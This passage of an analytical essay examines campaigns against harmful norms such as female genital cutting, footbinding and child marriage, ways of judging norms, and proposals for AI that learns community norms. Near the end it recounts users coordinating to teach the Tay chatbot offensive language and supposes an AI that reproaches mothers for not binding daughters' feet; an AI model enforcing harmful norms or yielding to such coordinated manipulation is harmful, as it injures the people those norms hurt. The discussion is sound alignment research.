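A campaign that persuades all the eager families spreads no further, because those families would soon have followed others anyway. Persuading ten reluctant families has far more effect, but they are harder to persuade and the campaign may not know who they are. Efferson, Vogt and Fehr concluded that targeting a representative sample of the population is safer than targeting enthusiasts.

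Choosing whom to target will not help much if the reluctant families ignore what others do. If all 70 would continue the practice regardless, persuading ten of them would win over the 30 eager families but none of the other 60. In a place like Gezira, where families with different practices live side by side, a campaign may have to persuade most families one at a time.

### Films, radio and rituals

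Campaigners who tell people that their customs are wrong can provoke a backlash, particularly if the campaigners are foreign. In *The Seduction of Applied Conformity*, Efferson, Vogt and Fehr describe an attempt to avoid this in Sudan, which Vogt and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2016. The researchers made four 90-minute films about love affairs and deception in an extended family. One film did not mention female genital cutting. In the other three, relatives disagreed about it for about 30 percent of the running time. They argued about health, religion and femininity in one film, a girl's marriage prospects in another, and all of these in the third. The films did not portray the characters who supported cutting as villains.

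The researchers randomly assigned the films to 122 communities and tested 7,729 people with the same kind of association test they had used in Gezira. A week later, the film with both arguments had moved the average score 0.11 points toward uncut girls, on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with the film that didn't mention cutting. The marriage film moved it by about 0.07 points, which was borderline statistically significant, and the effect of the values film was too small to distinguish from chance.

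These are small changes in snap judgments. The experiment shows that a film can shift attitudes for at least a week without lecturing anyone, but not that it can end a norm, because nobody measured whether fewer girls underwent cutting.

Between 1994 and 2003, Egypt's health ministry sponsored radio broadcasts about the medical dangers of female genital cutting, which some villages received better than others. La Ferrara and Yanagizawa-Drott report a 2022 study by Khalifa, which found that women exposed to the broadcasts as girls were 13 percent less likely to have been cut. Their husbands' families also paid 25 percent less in bride price. Parents who expected a lower bride price for an uncut daughter were apparently right, but some of them gave up the practice anyway.

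In Sierra Leone, female genital cutting is part of girls' initiation into Bondo, a women's secret society that also teaches them to be wives and mothers. A girl who refuses the cut misses the rest of the initiation too. *Changing Harmful Norms* (Corno and La Ferrara, 2019) set out to compare two ways of discouraging cutting. In some communities, a local organization led discussions of its consequences. In others, the organization encouraged people to keep the ceremony but replace the cut with a harmless sign they chose themselves.

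Three years later, both approaches had reduced the chance that a girl had been cut by 7 to 8 percentage points, or about 23 percent, according to La Ferrara and Yanagizawa-Drott. But CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, describes the result as a fall in mothers' intentions to cut, which would be weaker evidence. Either way, keeping the ceremony worked about as well as talking about health. The trial shows that people will accept a Bondo without cutting, but it gives no reason to think that a campaign has to preserve the ritual.

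### A milder practice as a way out

Until the late 1980s, nearly all girls in Somalia who were cut underwent infibulation. In the early 1990s, as religious leaders began to reject infibulation and endorse Sunna, a milder form of cutting, as consistent with Islam, parents switched quickly, and today most choose Sunna. *A Stepping Stone Approach to Understanding Harmful Norms* (Gulesci, Jindani and colleagues, 2021) examines whether a milder practice like this helps people to give up cutting altogether or makes them more comfortable continuing it in the milder form.

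In their model, each practice has some value to a family, but the family loses value if its practice differs from its neighbors', and it loses more if the difference is larger. Suppose that infibulation is worth 0, Sunna 0.5 and no cutting 1. Disapproval takes away 0.4 when the difference is between infibulation and Sunna or between Sunna and no cutting, and 1.5 when it is between infibulation and no cutting. The table shows what a family gets from each choice.

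| What everyone else does | Infibulation | Sunna | No cutting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infibulation | 0 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| Sunna | −0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

If everyone practices infibulation, no family will give up cutting altogether, but each gains a little by switching to Sunna, a less severe form. Once about 86 percent have switched, families do best by not cutting at all, and the rest of the village follows.

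With slightly different numbers, the village would not take the second step, from Sunna to no cutting. If disapproval from people who practice Sunna lowers the value of not cutting by 0.75 instead of 0.4, a family that stops cutting gets only 0.25, and the village stays with Sunna. The village also stays if Sunna becomes safer, say because nurses perform it, and the value of Sunna rises to 0.75. Making Sunna safer therefore makes it easier for a village to give up infibulation, but harder to then stop cutting altogether.

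In general, write u for the value of a practice and s for the disapproval between two practices, with L for infibulation, M for Sunna and H for no cutting. Sunna is a stepping stone if three conditions hold:

- s(LM) is no greater than u(M) − u(L), so that families will move from infibulation to Sunna.
- s(MH) is no greater than u(H) − u(M), so that they will then move from Sunna to no cutting.
- s(LH) − s(LM) is greater than u(H) − u(M), so that they would not have preferred to skip Sunna at the start.

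Together these imply that s(LH) is greater than s(LM) + s(MH), meaning that people must mind one big departure more than two small ones combined. If families would have given up infibulation directly, introducing a milder practice can only slow them down or stop them at the milder practice.

The 2021 version of the research, based on 4,130 households, found signs that Sunna might be a stepping stone in communities where people were fairly tolerant of uncut girls. The published version, *A Stepping Stone Approach to Norm Transitions* (Gulesci, Jindani and colleagues, 2025), concluded instead that Sunna may become the new norm. If Sunna were a stepping stone, parents choosing between Sunna and no cutting should have been less inclined to choose no cutting when infibulation was more common. One test found the opposite, though it had at most 60 observations.

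The researchers also estimated the model's parameters and simulated the future. Without intervention, Somalia stayed with Sunna in the simulation. When they moved 10 percent of people from Sunna to no cutting, the simulated population went on to abandon cutting completely, La Ferrara reports. The announcement in the Somali trial raised the share of girls whose parents meant to leave them uncut by about 3 percentage points. That is well short of 10, but not hopelessly far from it if the simulation is roughly right.

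So the shift seems to have stopped at Sunna for now. A Somali girl is still much better off than her grandmother was, because infibulation is more dangerous. Whether a campaign should promote a milder practice depends on how likely people are to give up the harsher one otherwise, which seemed very unlikely in Somalia in 1990.

### Payments that change what an action reveals

When people follow a norm to protect their reputation, giving them an excuse to break it can help. Motorcycle taxi drivers in Kampala, Uganda, feel pressure from other drivers to speed, although many privately dislike it. In an experiment by Raisaro, which La Ferrara and Yanagizawa-Drott describe, drivers received money for obeying the law, and other drivers knew about the payments. A driver could go slowly and say he was doing it for the money. The hockey league's helmet rule gave players a similar excuse.

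Payments may have reduced child marriage by changing what a delayed marriage implied about a girl. In a 2023 study by Buchmann and colleagues, parents received money if a daughter did not marry before 18. Girls eligible for two years of payments were 19 percentage points less likely to marry early, while a program of empowerment classes had no effect on child marriage. The researchers think the money mattered less as income than as an explanation for waiting. Marrying young had been a sign that a girl was traditional and obedient, but with payments available, suitors could no longer assume that a girl who waited lacked those qualities.

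Paying people to do what they think is right can also make them less willing to do it. In an experiment in Afghanistan, teachers reported fewer absent colleagues when they were offered a reward for doing so. Most had seen reporting as a moral duty, but nearly 70 percent found doing it for pay repugnant.

### When a law outruns the norm

A law against a private practice depends on people who are willing to report violations. In a 2017 model by Daron Acemoglu and Matthew Jackson, a strict law can therefore fail where a moderate one would work. Suppose each neighbor who supports a ban has a 10 percent chance of reporting a family that breaks it. With two such neighbors, the family has a 19 percent chance of being reported, and with ten, a 65 percent chance. If a ban is so far from current practice that hardly anyone supports it, people break it because they can do so safely. A government that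 tightens the law in stages may keep enough supporters to enforce each stage.

Senegal's 1999 ban on female genital cutting fits this account fairly well. Bettina Shell-Duncan and colleagues found in 2013 that the ban changed nothing where support for cutting was strong, and sometimes hardened resistance. Where some people already opposed cutting, it gave them another argument and helped them stop together. A later statistical study by García-Hombrados and Salgado found that the law reduced cutting overall. It also led parents to keep their daughters in school longer, apparently because an educated bride could bring a high bride price without being cut.

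Laws against child marriage have also worked unevenly. La Ferrara and Yanagizawa-Drott, citing a study by Wilson, report that in 17 low- and middle-income countries that raised the minimum marriage age between 1995 and 2012, early marriage declined mainly in cities, where fewer people still supported it.

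## By what standard can a stable norm be called bad?

A campaign can move a village from one norm to another, but we can't determine from game theory whether the change is an improvement. In the village game, everyone prefers all B to all A. We can conclude from this that A is bad only if we also assume that people ought to get what they prefer.

In *Evaluating Bad Norms*, Thrasher (2018) looks for a way to judge norms without parochialism, the mistake of measuring other people's customs by one's own. Critics usually argue that a norm is bad because everyone would prefer another, because it seriously harms people who did not consent, because its own followers would reject it under better conditions, or because it violates rights.

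### Would everyone prefer another norm?

The least controversial complaint about a norm is that it is inefficient, meaning that everyone would be better off under another norm they could sustain. Making this complaint requires no values beyond respect for what people want. Playing hockey without helmets nearly meets this definition, since players almost always voted to require helmets when the ballot was secret.

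But a norm is not inefficient if even one person gains from it. Slavery wasn't inefficient in this sense, because slaveholders lost from abolition. Nor is honor killing in Thrasher and Handfield's model, because the grooms' families gain a little from the signal.

Economists often use a looser test, which counts a norm as inefficient if those who would gain from ending it could compensate those who would lose. Suppose that binding a girl's feet is worth 4 to her parents and costs her 10. In principle, she could pay them 5 to stop, and both she and her parents would be better off, but a five-year-old can't pay her parents anything. If binding cost her only 3, the test wouldn't count the custom as inefficient, even though she would still suffer for her parents' benefit.

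### Serious harm without consent

Most people object to footbinding simply because it crippled small children who had no say. By this standard, a norm is bad if it seriously harms people who haven't agreed to it, even if others gain. Slavery, honor killing and the infibulation of young girls are clearly bad for the same reason. Dueling is harder to judge. Hamilton agreed to meet Burr, but only because he thought refusing would ruin him, and his wife and children had not agreed.

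Parents also put children through surgery and other painful things for their own good, so we need something to compare the harm with. In a village where every family practised footbinding, a mother could argue that her daughter was better off with bound feet, because otherwise she might never marry. In the marriage game she would be right, but every family would do better still if nobody practised it. A norm can therefore be terrible even when the parents who follow it are doing their best, because we should compare what a parent did with what she could have done alone, but compare the norm with another norm the village could have sustained.

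Researchers also disagree about how much harm female genital cutting does. In 2012 the Public Policy Advisory Network, a group of doctors, anthropologists, legal scholars and feminists, published *Seven Things to Know about Female Genital Surgeries in Africa*. Bettina Shell-Duncan, who led much of the research in Senegambia, helped revise it. The Network argued that medical complications are infrequent and that a high percentage of women who have been cut have "rich sexual lives".

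The Network also criticized a large 2006 WHO study of childbirth. In that study, 193 of 6,595 births to infibulated women ended in the baby's death (2.9 percent), compared with 296 of 7,171 births to women who had not been cut (4.1 percent). Infibulation looked more dangerous only after the WHO's researchers adjusted the numbers statistically. Some adjustment was probably right, because the women came from six countries and a raw comparison mixes the effect of cutting with differences between those countries. But the Network fairly complained that the study didn't show the results for each country, which would have let readers check.

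The Hastings Center's *Western Media Coverage of Female Genital Surgeries in Africa is "Hyperbolic"* (2012) summarizes three replies to the Network. In one, the obstetrician Nawal Nour cited a large review of studies in which women who had undergone cutting were more likely to report pain during sex, a lack of desire and less satisfaction. In another, the bioethicists Nikola Biller-Andorno and Verina Wild pointed out that nobody could ethically run a randomized trial of cutting. Waiting for better data before objecting is therefore not neutral, because it leaves girls unprotected in the meantime. This reply is strong for infibulation but much weaker for the mildest practices, such as a nick that draws blood but removes no tissue.

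### What would followers choose?

A critic can also judge a norm by what the people who live under it think of it, provided they are free of fear and mistaken beliefs. Most of the young husbands surveyed in Riyadh privately supported women's right to work but underestimated how many others did. In a case of pluralistic ignorance like this, an outsider who criticizes the norm agrees with what most insiders privately think.

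People who follow a norm don't always privately agree with its critics. The Network denied that African parents are trapped in a tradition they would like to escape, and the survey in Senegambia supports that denial, since hardly any mothers there both opposed cutting and expected it for their girls.

Better information can change such opinions. The women of Malicounda turned against cutting after they compared their injuries and heard from their imam that Islam didn't require it. They seem to have corrected some factual beliefs rather than adopted a foreign morality. Their change of mind would be weaker evidence that the norm was bad if their teacher had exaggerated the dangers, as the Network accuses many campaigners of doing.

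Moving to another country can change people's choices too. Ahmadu, Bader and colleagues (2025) report in *Harms of the current global anti-FGM campaign* that migrants who expect to stay in richer countries overwhelmingly give up cutting, and offer this as a reason to stop treating migrant families as suspects. The finding also suggests that many parents had followed the custom because of where they lived, not out of settled conviction. But the new country's laws and marriage pool also put pressure on parents, so we can't assume they are now choosing freely.

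Nobody has revived footbinding or the formal duel since they died out. This is some evidence that the customs were bad, because people who have lived under both the old norm and the new one should be good judges, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose that in the marriage game a bound daughter's earnings outweighed the harm to her family by 2, so that parents were better off when everyone bound. If one family went back to binding on its own, it would get 2 instead of 10, because its daughter would find no husband. The village would therefore never return to the custom, even if every parent preferred it.

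Cases in which people take up a practice against the wishes of those around them are more revealing. Earp (2016), in *Between Moral Relativism and Moral Hypocrisy*, cites the anthropologist Lori Leonard's account of teenage girls who adopted genital cutting over the objections of all the adults in their community. Their case challenges the assumption that no girl would choose it, although teenagers also take up smoking against adult advice.

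### Adaptive preferences

A woman who grew up where every respectable woman had undergone cutting may sincerely want it for her daughters. Philosophers call such a wish an adaptive preference. Jon Elster, who introduced the term, had in mind the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. He considered these preferences irrational because people form them unconsciously. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* lists them among the hard cases for theories of what it means to choose for oneself.

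Surveys of satisfaction can't settle whether a norm is good, because the more a norm has shaped what people want, the more satisfied with it they will say they are.

Martha Nussbaum's solution is to set out a list of capabilities, including health and bodily integrity, that every society owes its members whether or not they ask for them. Serene Khader thinks that this approach makes poor women look like mere victims of backward cultures. In her view, people who put up with mistreatment in one part of life often stand up for themselves in others. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* discusses her book of that name, in which she defines an adaptive preference by three conditions:

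- It is inconsistent with basic flourishing, a minimal idea of living well that people from different cultures could share.
- The person formed it in conditions that made flourishing difficult.
- We believe that she might give it up if she examined it and experienced better conditions.

Khader warns outsiders against identifying adaptive preferences too readily. They may assume that a mother who has her daughter cut wishes for it, when her choice shows only that she prefers it to her other options. They may overlook a trade-off, as when a woman who cares about her health risks HIV to avoid angering the husband she depends on. They may also mistake an unfamiliar way of living well for deprivation.

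Nobody can use her definition without first deciding what flourishing requires. A critic who dismisses a mother's approval of cutting as adaptive has already judged that cutting is bad for girls, and needs some other argument for that judgment, most likely one about harm or rights.

The same doubt applies to the critics' preferences, because someone who finds cutting repulsive probably learned that reaction while growing up too. Ahmadu and colleagues describe women whose self-esteem plummeted after they heard negative comments about the practice. Those women may have come to see their situation more clearly, or they may have adapted to a new norm.

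A woman who was not cut as a child can still choose cutting as an adult, but a woman who was cut can't undo it. This is a good reason to let each woman decide for herself as an adult, and we can accept it without deciding whose preferences are genuine. Waiting may expose a girl to mockery or take away the meaning of a coming-of-age rite, but most of that harm comes from the norm and would shrink if other families waited too.

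### Rights that do not depend on opinion

*Public health round-up* reports that the heads of six UN bodies issued a joint statement in February 2026 calling female genital mutilation a violation of human rights that "cannot be justified on any grounds". Earp divides the WHO and UN's older case against the practice into three arguments: it is harmful, it discriminates against women, and it violates rights such as physical integrity.

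Rights give grounds for condemning some norms that the other standards would allow. Slavery would be wrong even if it made a society richer and the slaves had learned to be content. But somebody has to say which rights people have, and a strict list can rule out compromises that would reduce suffering.

In 1996, Somali mothers in Seattle asked doctors at Harborview Medical Center to nick their daughters' genitals as a substitute for a more severe operation. The doctors agreed to make a small symbolic cut under anesthesia, removing no tissue, on girls who consented. The plan collapsed after opponents sent hate mail and death threats. If the girls would otherwise have undergone the severe operation, as the doctors feared, the nick would have spared them serious harm. But the WHO and UN count even a nick as a violation of girls' rights.

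### The relativist objection

Relativists hold that right and wrong depend on a particular group's standards, and the study of norms gives them a good argument. People learn what is decent from those around them, who praise some acts and punish others. A Gambian woman who mocks an uncut co-wife and a Londoner who calls cutting barbaric both learned their reactions this way, and both feel sure they are right. Nobody can check who is right from a standpoint free of all norms. Ahmadu and colleagues add that in some societies a person's body belongs partly to her kin, so even the demand for individual consent may be a local custom.

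How people come to hold a belief doesn't settle whether it is true. We also learn most of what we know about medicine from other people. A relativist can still answer that there are facts about medicine but not about ethics, and game theory can't resolve that dispute.

Relativism has more trouble explaining reformers. If "wrong" simply means "condemned by one's group", the women of Malicounda were mistaken when they first objected to cutting and became right once enough neighbors agreed. An AI system that took a community's norms as its standard of conduct would face the same problem. It is also unclear which group counts as one's own. In Gezira, families who cut their daughters live next door to families who don't. Where kin decide what happens to a girl's body, the relatives with authority usually make the decision, and the girl is unlikely to be one of them.

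Relativism does not support tolerance either. If a society's norms require its members to stop female genital cutting in other countries, relativism implies that they are right to try. Anyone who thinks such interference is wrong in every society has accepted at least one universal rule.

Ahmadu and colleagues complain of injustice and double standards, which makes sense only if Western governments have a duty to be fair. So an essay in UnHerd was wrong to accuse them of relativism. Some of these 26 authors oppose cutting any child, girl or boy, without medical need. Others would leave the decision to parents unless the practice does serious harm.

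### Circumcision, cosmetic surgery and double standards

The anti-colonial objection is that powerful countries enforce supposedly universal standards only against weaker ones. Earp's example is a 1985 British law that banned female circumcision. A girl could still have surgery on her genitals if her distress about them threatened her mental health, but not if the distress came from a belief that custom or ritual required the operation. The law therefore allowed surgery to fit the majority's idea of a normal body but not a minority's.

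Some operations that the WHO classes as mutilation, such as trimming the inner labia, are anatomically the same as cosmetic surgery that Western clinics sell, sometimes to girls under 18. Most countries also permit male circumcision, including where it is more dangerous than many forms of female cutting. Earp reports that at least 400 boys and young men died from traditional circumcision in two South African provinces between 2008 and 2014.

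Enforcement can also harm the girls it is meant to protect. In an Australian case described by Ahmadu and colleagues, two girls endured medical examinations over six years before both sides agreed that neither girl had an injury.

Defenders of the distinction argue that adults consent to cosmetic surgery, though this does not cover teenagers whose parents consent for them. They also argue that male circumcision has medical benefits. The WHO and UN say that it lowers a man's risk of acquiring HIV by about 60 percent, but Earp notes that the evidence comes from adult volunteers in Africa, who could decide for themselves.

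A further reply is that female cutting discriminates against women. The Network answers that nearly every society that cuts girls also circumcises boys, and that women usually run the operations on girls. But mothers bound their daughters' feet too, so female control doesn't show that a custom serves women. Buyers and husbands also took infibulation as proof of virginity, a purpose male circumcision lacks. The discrimination argument is weaker when a community only nicks its girls and also circumcises its boys.

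Even if the double standard is real, it doesn't show that cutting girls is acceptable. If two practices are alike and a government bans only one, it is wrong about at least one of them, but the inconsistency doesn't show which. The government could become consistent by permitting mild cutting of girls or by protecting boys as well. Earp argues for protecting everyone. In his view, nobody in Western societies should alter a person's genitals without medical need unless that person gives informed consent, whatever their sex.

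African critics of cutting also reject the idea that opposition to it is a Western imposition. Nimco Ali, a British-Somali campaigner quoted by Lotte Hughes and Ellen Gruenbaum in The Elephant, wrote that "FGM is not an African issue, just as rape is not a cultural trait". Gruenbaum defends the 2025 essay there, having helped write it. AWRA's *Violence Against Girls Is Not a Thought Experiment* accepts that racial profiling and mistrust of doctors are real concerns, but objects that scholars debate them "often without us", meaning survivors. Burrage (2026), in *Are Anti-FGM Campaigns Harmful*, accepts that people may question strategy but thinks they have a duty to oppose cutting.

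The anti-colonial objection is strongest against selective laws and intrusive enforcement. It is a much weaker defense of infibulation, which would injure girls even if every Western government were consistent.

### The cases compared

The four standards lead to the most similar conclusions about footbinding and infibulation, where the main doubt is whether everyone would have gained from ending them. The conclusions differ most for a ritual nick, which does little physical harm but which the WHO treats as a violation of rights. Male circumcision is difficult because even people who accept the same standard disagree about how it applies.

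| Norm | Would everyone prefer another norm? | Serious harm without consent? | Would followers reject it under better conditions? | Does it violate rights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hockey without helmets | Nearly everyone | No, adults take the risk | Yes, by secret ballot | No |
| Footbinding | Not if parents gained from girls' handwork | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Infibulation | Unclear | Yes | Often; most Somali parents now choose a milder form | Yes |
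| Ritual nick of a girl | Unclear | Little physical harm | Disputed | Yes, according to the WHO |
| Circumcision of boys | No, many parents value it | Disputed; severe in some traditional rites | Disputed | Disputed; Earp would require consent |
| Dueling | Not if the threat of a duel protected some reputations | Partly; duelists agreed, their families did not | Some, including Hamilton | Disputed |
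| Honor killing | No, in the signaling model grooms' families gain | Yes | Unknown | Yes |
| Saudi norm against wives working | No, some men want to keep it | It restricts women more than it injures them | Yes, most young husbands surveyed | Yes |

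## How do proposals for norm-following AI deal with harmful norms?

AI developers have to decide how their systems should treat disputed practices, such as the circumcision of boys. The usual aim is to give AI good values. Some researchers think that AI should instead learn and follow the norms of each community it works in. They then need to say what AI should do in communities whose norms are harmful.

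### Why norms instead of values?

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, argue that much thinking about AI safety rests on an unstated assumption that people with enough time, information and freedom from bias would eventually agree on a single set of values, which AI could then adopt. The researchers, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, doubt this because education and time to think have not removed deep moral disagreements. Societies still hold together because courts, legislatures and habits of compromise keep these disagreements from turning violent. An AI built around one set of values would impose some people's judgment on everyone else, and Leibo and colleagues expect those who disagree to resist.

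The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield adds the practical reason that no set of instructions covers every case. *Alignment is social* (Hadfield, 2025) describes a robot that earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. If a vase appears in its path, the robot knocks it over, because nothing in its training involved vases. A worker paid on the same terms walks around the vase, because he can imagine his employer charging him for it or his neighbors thinking him an idiot. Hadfield wants AI to have the worker's ability to predict what the people around it will accept.

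She also doubts that engineers can copy values into a machine. At a 2020 seminar, described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *How can researching normativity help us align AI with human values?*, she called values "the equilibria of a normative system" and said that machines should align with those equilibria. But footbinding was also an equilibrium, so this approach could align machines with harmful norms.

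### The appropriateness framework

Leibo and colleagues call their alternative the appropriateness framework, and their longest account of it is *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024). In this theory, people mostly decide what to do by asking what someone like them does in a situation like this one. People answer from memory and experience, much as a language model continues a text.

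Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, formally define norms in terms of sanctions, which must change which action is more likely. A behavior is normative when a conventional pattern of sanctioning, shared among strangers, encourages it or discourages the alternative. This definition refers only to how people treat one another, so a behavior can be a norm even if everyone privately hates it.

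In 2025, Leibo and colleagues proposed four principles for designing AI:

- Contextual grounding means that an AI should know where it is and whom it is dealing with. A joke that suits a comedy-writing assistant may not suit a technical help desk.
- Community customization means that each community shapes the norms of the AI it uses, within limits set by the wider society.
- Continual adaptation means that the AI keeps learning from people's approval and disapproval.
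- Polycentric governance means that users, app developers, platforms and regulators share authority, with overlapping roles.

A company would supply a general model and each community would adapt its own copy. The AI could learn from the tone of users' messages, records of whom a forum's moderators banned, and people scolding one another.

Hadfield puts more emphasis on institutions, a word she uses broadly, for courts and legislatures but also for talk around a campfire about who failed to bring food. An aligned AI, in her sense, can enter an unfamiliar community, work out what people there accept, and keep up as that changes, rather than carry a fixed list of rules. Her research group is testing whether AI agents do this better when they pay special attention to what others punish. Hadfield thinks punishment sustains a normative system, so anyone who wants to understand the system should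 learn to predict punishment.

### A norm-learning algorithm

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, built agents that learn norms by watching. The agents live in a simulated world where they pick apples, which grow more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. A newcomer proceeds as follows:

1. It starts with 68 possible rules and gives each a low probability. One rule forbids taking apples from another agent's territory, and another requires cleaners to clean the river when it is more than 30 percent dirty.
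2. It watches what another agent does. For each rule, it calculates how likely that action would be if the other agent knew the rule and otherwise pursued its own interests.
3. It uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of rules that make the action more likely and lower the probability of rules that make it less likely.
4. It obeys every rule whose probability has passed a threshold. In some experiments it instead tries out rules at random, choosing the more probable ones more often.
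5. It plans its own actions to earn as much as it can, counting any violation of those rules as a cost.

Suppose a newcomer initially thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a rule is in force, and obeys the rule once that chance reaches 95 percent. It sees an agent walk past ripe apples on a neighbor's land, which agents would do 90 percent of the time if the rule were in force and 30 percent of the time if it weren't. Each sighting like this triples the odds that the rule is in force, so the newcomer starts obeying it after six sightings.

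Suppose a similar learner watches families in a footbinding village. A family would bind its daughter's feet 90 percent of the time if there were a norm, but only 1 percent of the time otherwise, because binding is harmful and would bring no benefit. Each binding the learner sees multiplies the odds of a norm by 90, and two are enough for it to infer the norm. A practice that goes against people's interests is strong evidence of a norm, so this kind of learner would be especially quick to pick up norms that hurt their own followers.

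In the experiments, a newcomer needed only 300 steps to learn most of the five rules that three experienced agents followed, whereas earlier trial-and-error methods needed millions. By the end it had adopted, on average, 83 percent of the real rules, but 68 percent of the rules it had adopted did not exist. For example, newcomers concluded that nobody was allowed to move when the river was more than 55 percent dirty, because the experienced agents kept it cleaner than that. An AI with this fault might hold people to rules that their community doesn't have.

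When three newcomers started out together, each assuming that the others were following some shared set of rules, they soon agreed on one, though many of its rules served no purpose. Nobody in these experiments punished anyone. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan think the pointless rules survived because the agents counted any violation as a loss, and they note that such losses can also stabilize harmful norms. Once agents are confident of a set of rules, a large enough loss will keep it in place whatever the rules are, just as enough punishment will in Boyd and Richerson's model.

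### Silly rules

Pointless rules may be useful to a group. In 2019, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, McKane Andrus and Gillian Hadfield used the term "silly rules" for rules with no direct effect on anyone's welfare, such as a rule about the shape of a fork. Serious offenses may be rare, so a newcomer could wait a long time to learn whether a group still punishes them. If people also scold anyone who uses the wrong fork, the newcomer sees rules enforced every day. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute, simulated groups with silly rules recovered from disturbances more easily and recognized sooner when their equilibrium had shifted.

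Raphael Köster and colleagues found another benefit in 2022, using artificial agents that foraged for berries. One kind of berry was poisonous, but its effects were delayed, so the agents had trouble learning to avoid it. They did better when they punished one another for eating it, and better still when they also punished eating a harmless kind, because the extra rule gave them more practice at enforcement.

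Silly rules make a norm-learner's task harder because people punish violations of silly and important rules similarly. Leibo and colleagues argue that even members of a culture can't reliably tell the two apart. This is a reason for caution, since an AI that dismissed every rule whose purpose it couldn't see would have told Tukanoan women to stop washing and grating their manioc. But a harmful rule can also look the same to members of the culture. The research on silly rules doesn't justify harmful ones, because a rule about forks would give people the same information and practice as footbinding without crippling anyone.

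### The objection

Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that norms can be harmful. In 2024 they pointed out that people once considered slavery appropriate, that norms lead women to take on more than their share of thankless work, and that a habit of avoiding politics can hide how unpopular a dictatorship is. In their 2026 paper, they wrote that there is "no requirement for conventions and norms to be fair or efficient" and that some norms last because of entrenched power.

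These concessions lead to a serious objection, which is that the AI learns from the same sanctions that keep a harmful norm in place. In parts of Gambia, women mock a co-wife who has not undergone genital cutting, and an AI that studied this mockery would conclude that cutting was appropriate there. It would be right about what the norm is, so more accurate data wouldn't change its conclusion.

The people a norm harms may also have no power to sanction anyone. When the girl in Shaanxi cried as her mother bound her feet, her mother hit her. By the 2026 paper's formal definition, the girl's crying would count as a sanction only if it had made her mother likely to choose differently. It didn't, so an AI that learned norms from sanctions would learn only from the mother hitting her.

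Safeguards against manipulation could make this problem worse. In 2016, a group of users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to produce offensive language. To prevent a repeat, Leibo and colleagues suggest checking whether a user is a trustworthy guide to the norm and testing whether the system can withstand coordinated pressure. But the members of an anti-footbinding society were also a coordinated minority, and their disapproval of bound feet was a poor guide to what most people then approved of. A filter designed to stop people like Tay's abusers could also stop reformers, unless its designers could tell the two groups apart without relying on the existing norm.

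An AI might also do some of the sanctioning itself. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a companion chatbot should reflect society's norms as well as its user's wishes, and should gently reproach a user who violates those norms. Their example is a user who tries out extremist jokes. In a village that practices footbinding, a chatbot designed this way would reproach a mother for not binding her daughter's feet. Leibo and colleagues worry about whether people would see such reproaches as legitimate, and say that a government that made AI enforce politeness would seem "relatively dystopian".

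### The marriage game with a conforming AI

Extending the marriage game with invented numbers can illustrate how much such an AI might matter. Suppose families rely on an AI for introductions and advice, and it treats a family better the more common the family's practice is. If a share x of families bind, the AI gives a family that binds an extra payoff of sx and a family that abstains an extra payoff of s(1 − x). The AI therefore adds s(2x − 1) to the advantage of binding.

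The advantage of binding is b(2x − 1) − c without the AI and (b + s)(2x − 1) − c with it, where b is the value of a marriage and c is the cost of binding. The AI therefore lowers the tipping point from 1/2 + c/(2b) to 1/2 + c/(2(b + s)). The table uses the earlier values, b = 10 and c = 2, and sets s = 10.

| Share of families that bind | Advantage of binding without the AI | Added by the AI | Advantage of binding with the AI |
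|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| 60% | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 55% | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 50% | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| 0% | −12 | −10 | −22 |

The tipping point falls from 60 to 55 percent, so reformers must persuade slightly more than 45 percent of families to stop together instead of slightly more than 40. This change is modest, and even a far more influential AI couldn't raise the required share above half. But a family that stops alone now loses 18 instead of 8. In the model that Belloc and Bowles used, with β at 1, a family would stop alone by mistake about once in 66 million times instead of once in 3,000.

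The AI has no preference for binding itself. It would hinder reformers while they were a minority. Once fewer than half of families practiced binding, it would favor those who abstained and later help keep the custom from returning, but by then reformers would no longer need its help.

### Do the replies work?

One reply is that communities could customize AI only within limits. Leibo and colleagues would hold them to "broader societal constraints", and the company supplying the base model would keep its basic safeguards. If these limits are simply the norms of the wider society, they protect a girl only when the wider society objects to what her village does, and in the northern wheat provinces of China in 1850 it did not object to footbinding.

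If the limits include a rule against helping anyone injure a child, they protect the girl wherever she lives. But the AI is then judging the practice by whether it does serious harm without consent, whatever the village thinks. Suppose that in the marriage game this rule leads the AI to reduce the payoff of each family that binds by g, while it still favors the common practice in other ways. The tipping point is then 1/2 + (c + g)/(2(b + s)). If s is 10, g has to be 2 just to bring the tipping point back to 60 percent, its level without the AI.

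Leibo and colleagues expect people to disagree about the limits. For example, an extremist network might customize its chatbot to deny the Holocaust. They wrote in 2024 that there is "clearly no single answer" to whether the base model's supplier should prevent this. The next year they added that accepting disagreement doesn't mean "anything goes", because societies can justify condemning acts such as war crimes as a way to protect pluralism and peaceful coexistence. That justification may not cover footbinding, which didn't threaten pluralism or peaceful coexistence.

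Continual adaptation helps, because an AI that never updated would do much more damage. Suppose the AI in the marriage game had learned its norms when every family bound. It would keep giving 10 to every family that bound and nothing to any that stopped. The tipping point would be 10 percent, so about 90 percent of families would have to stop together. With an AI that keeps up with current practice, the tipping point is 55 percent. That is still below the 60 percent without any AI, because adaptation lets the AI follow a change but doesn't help anyone start one.

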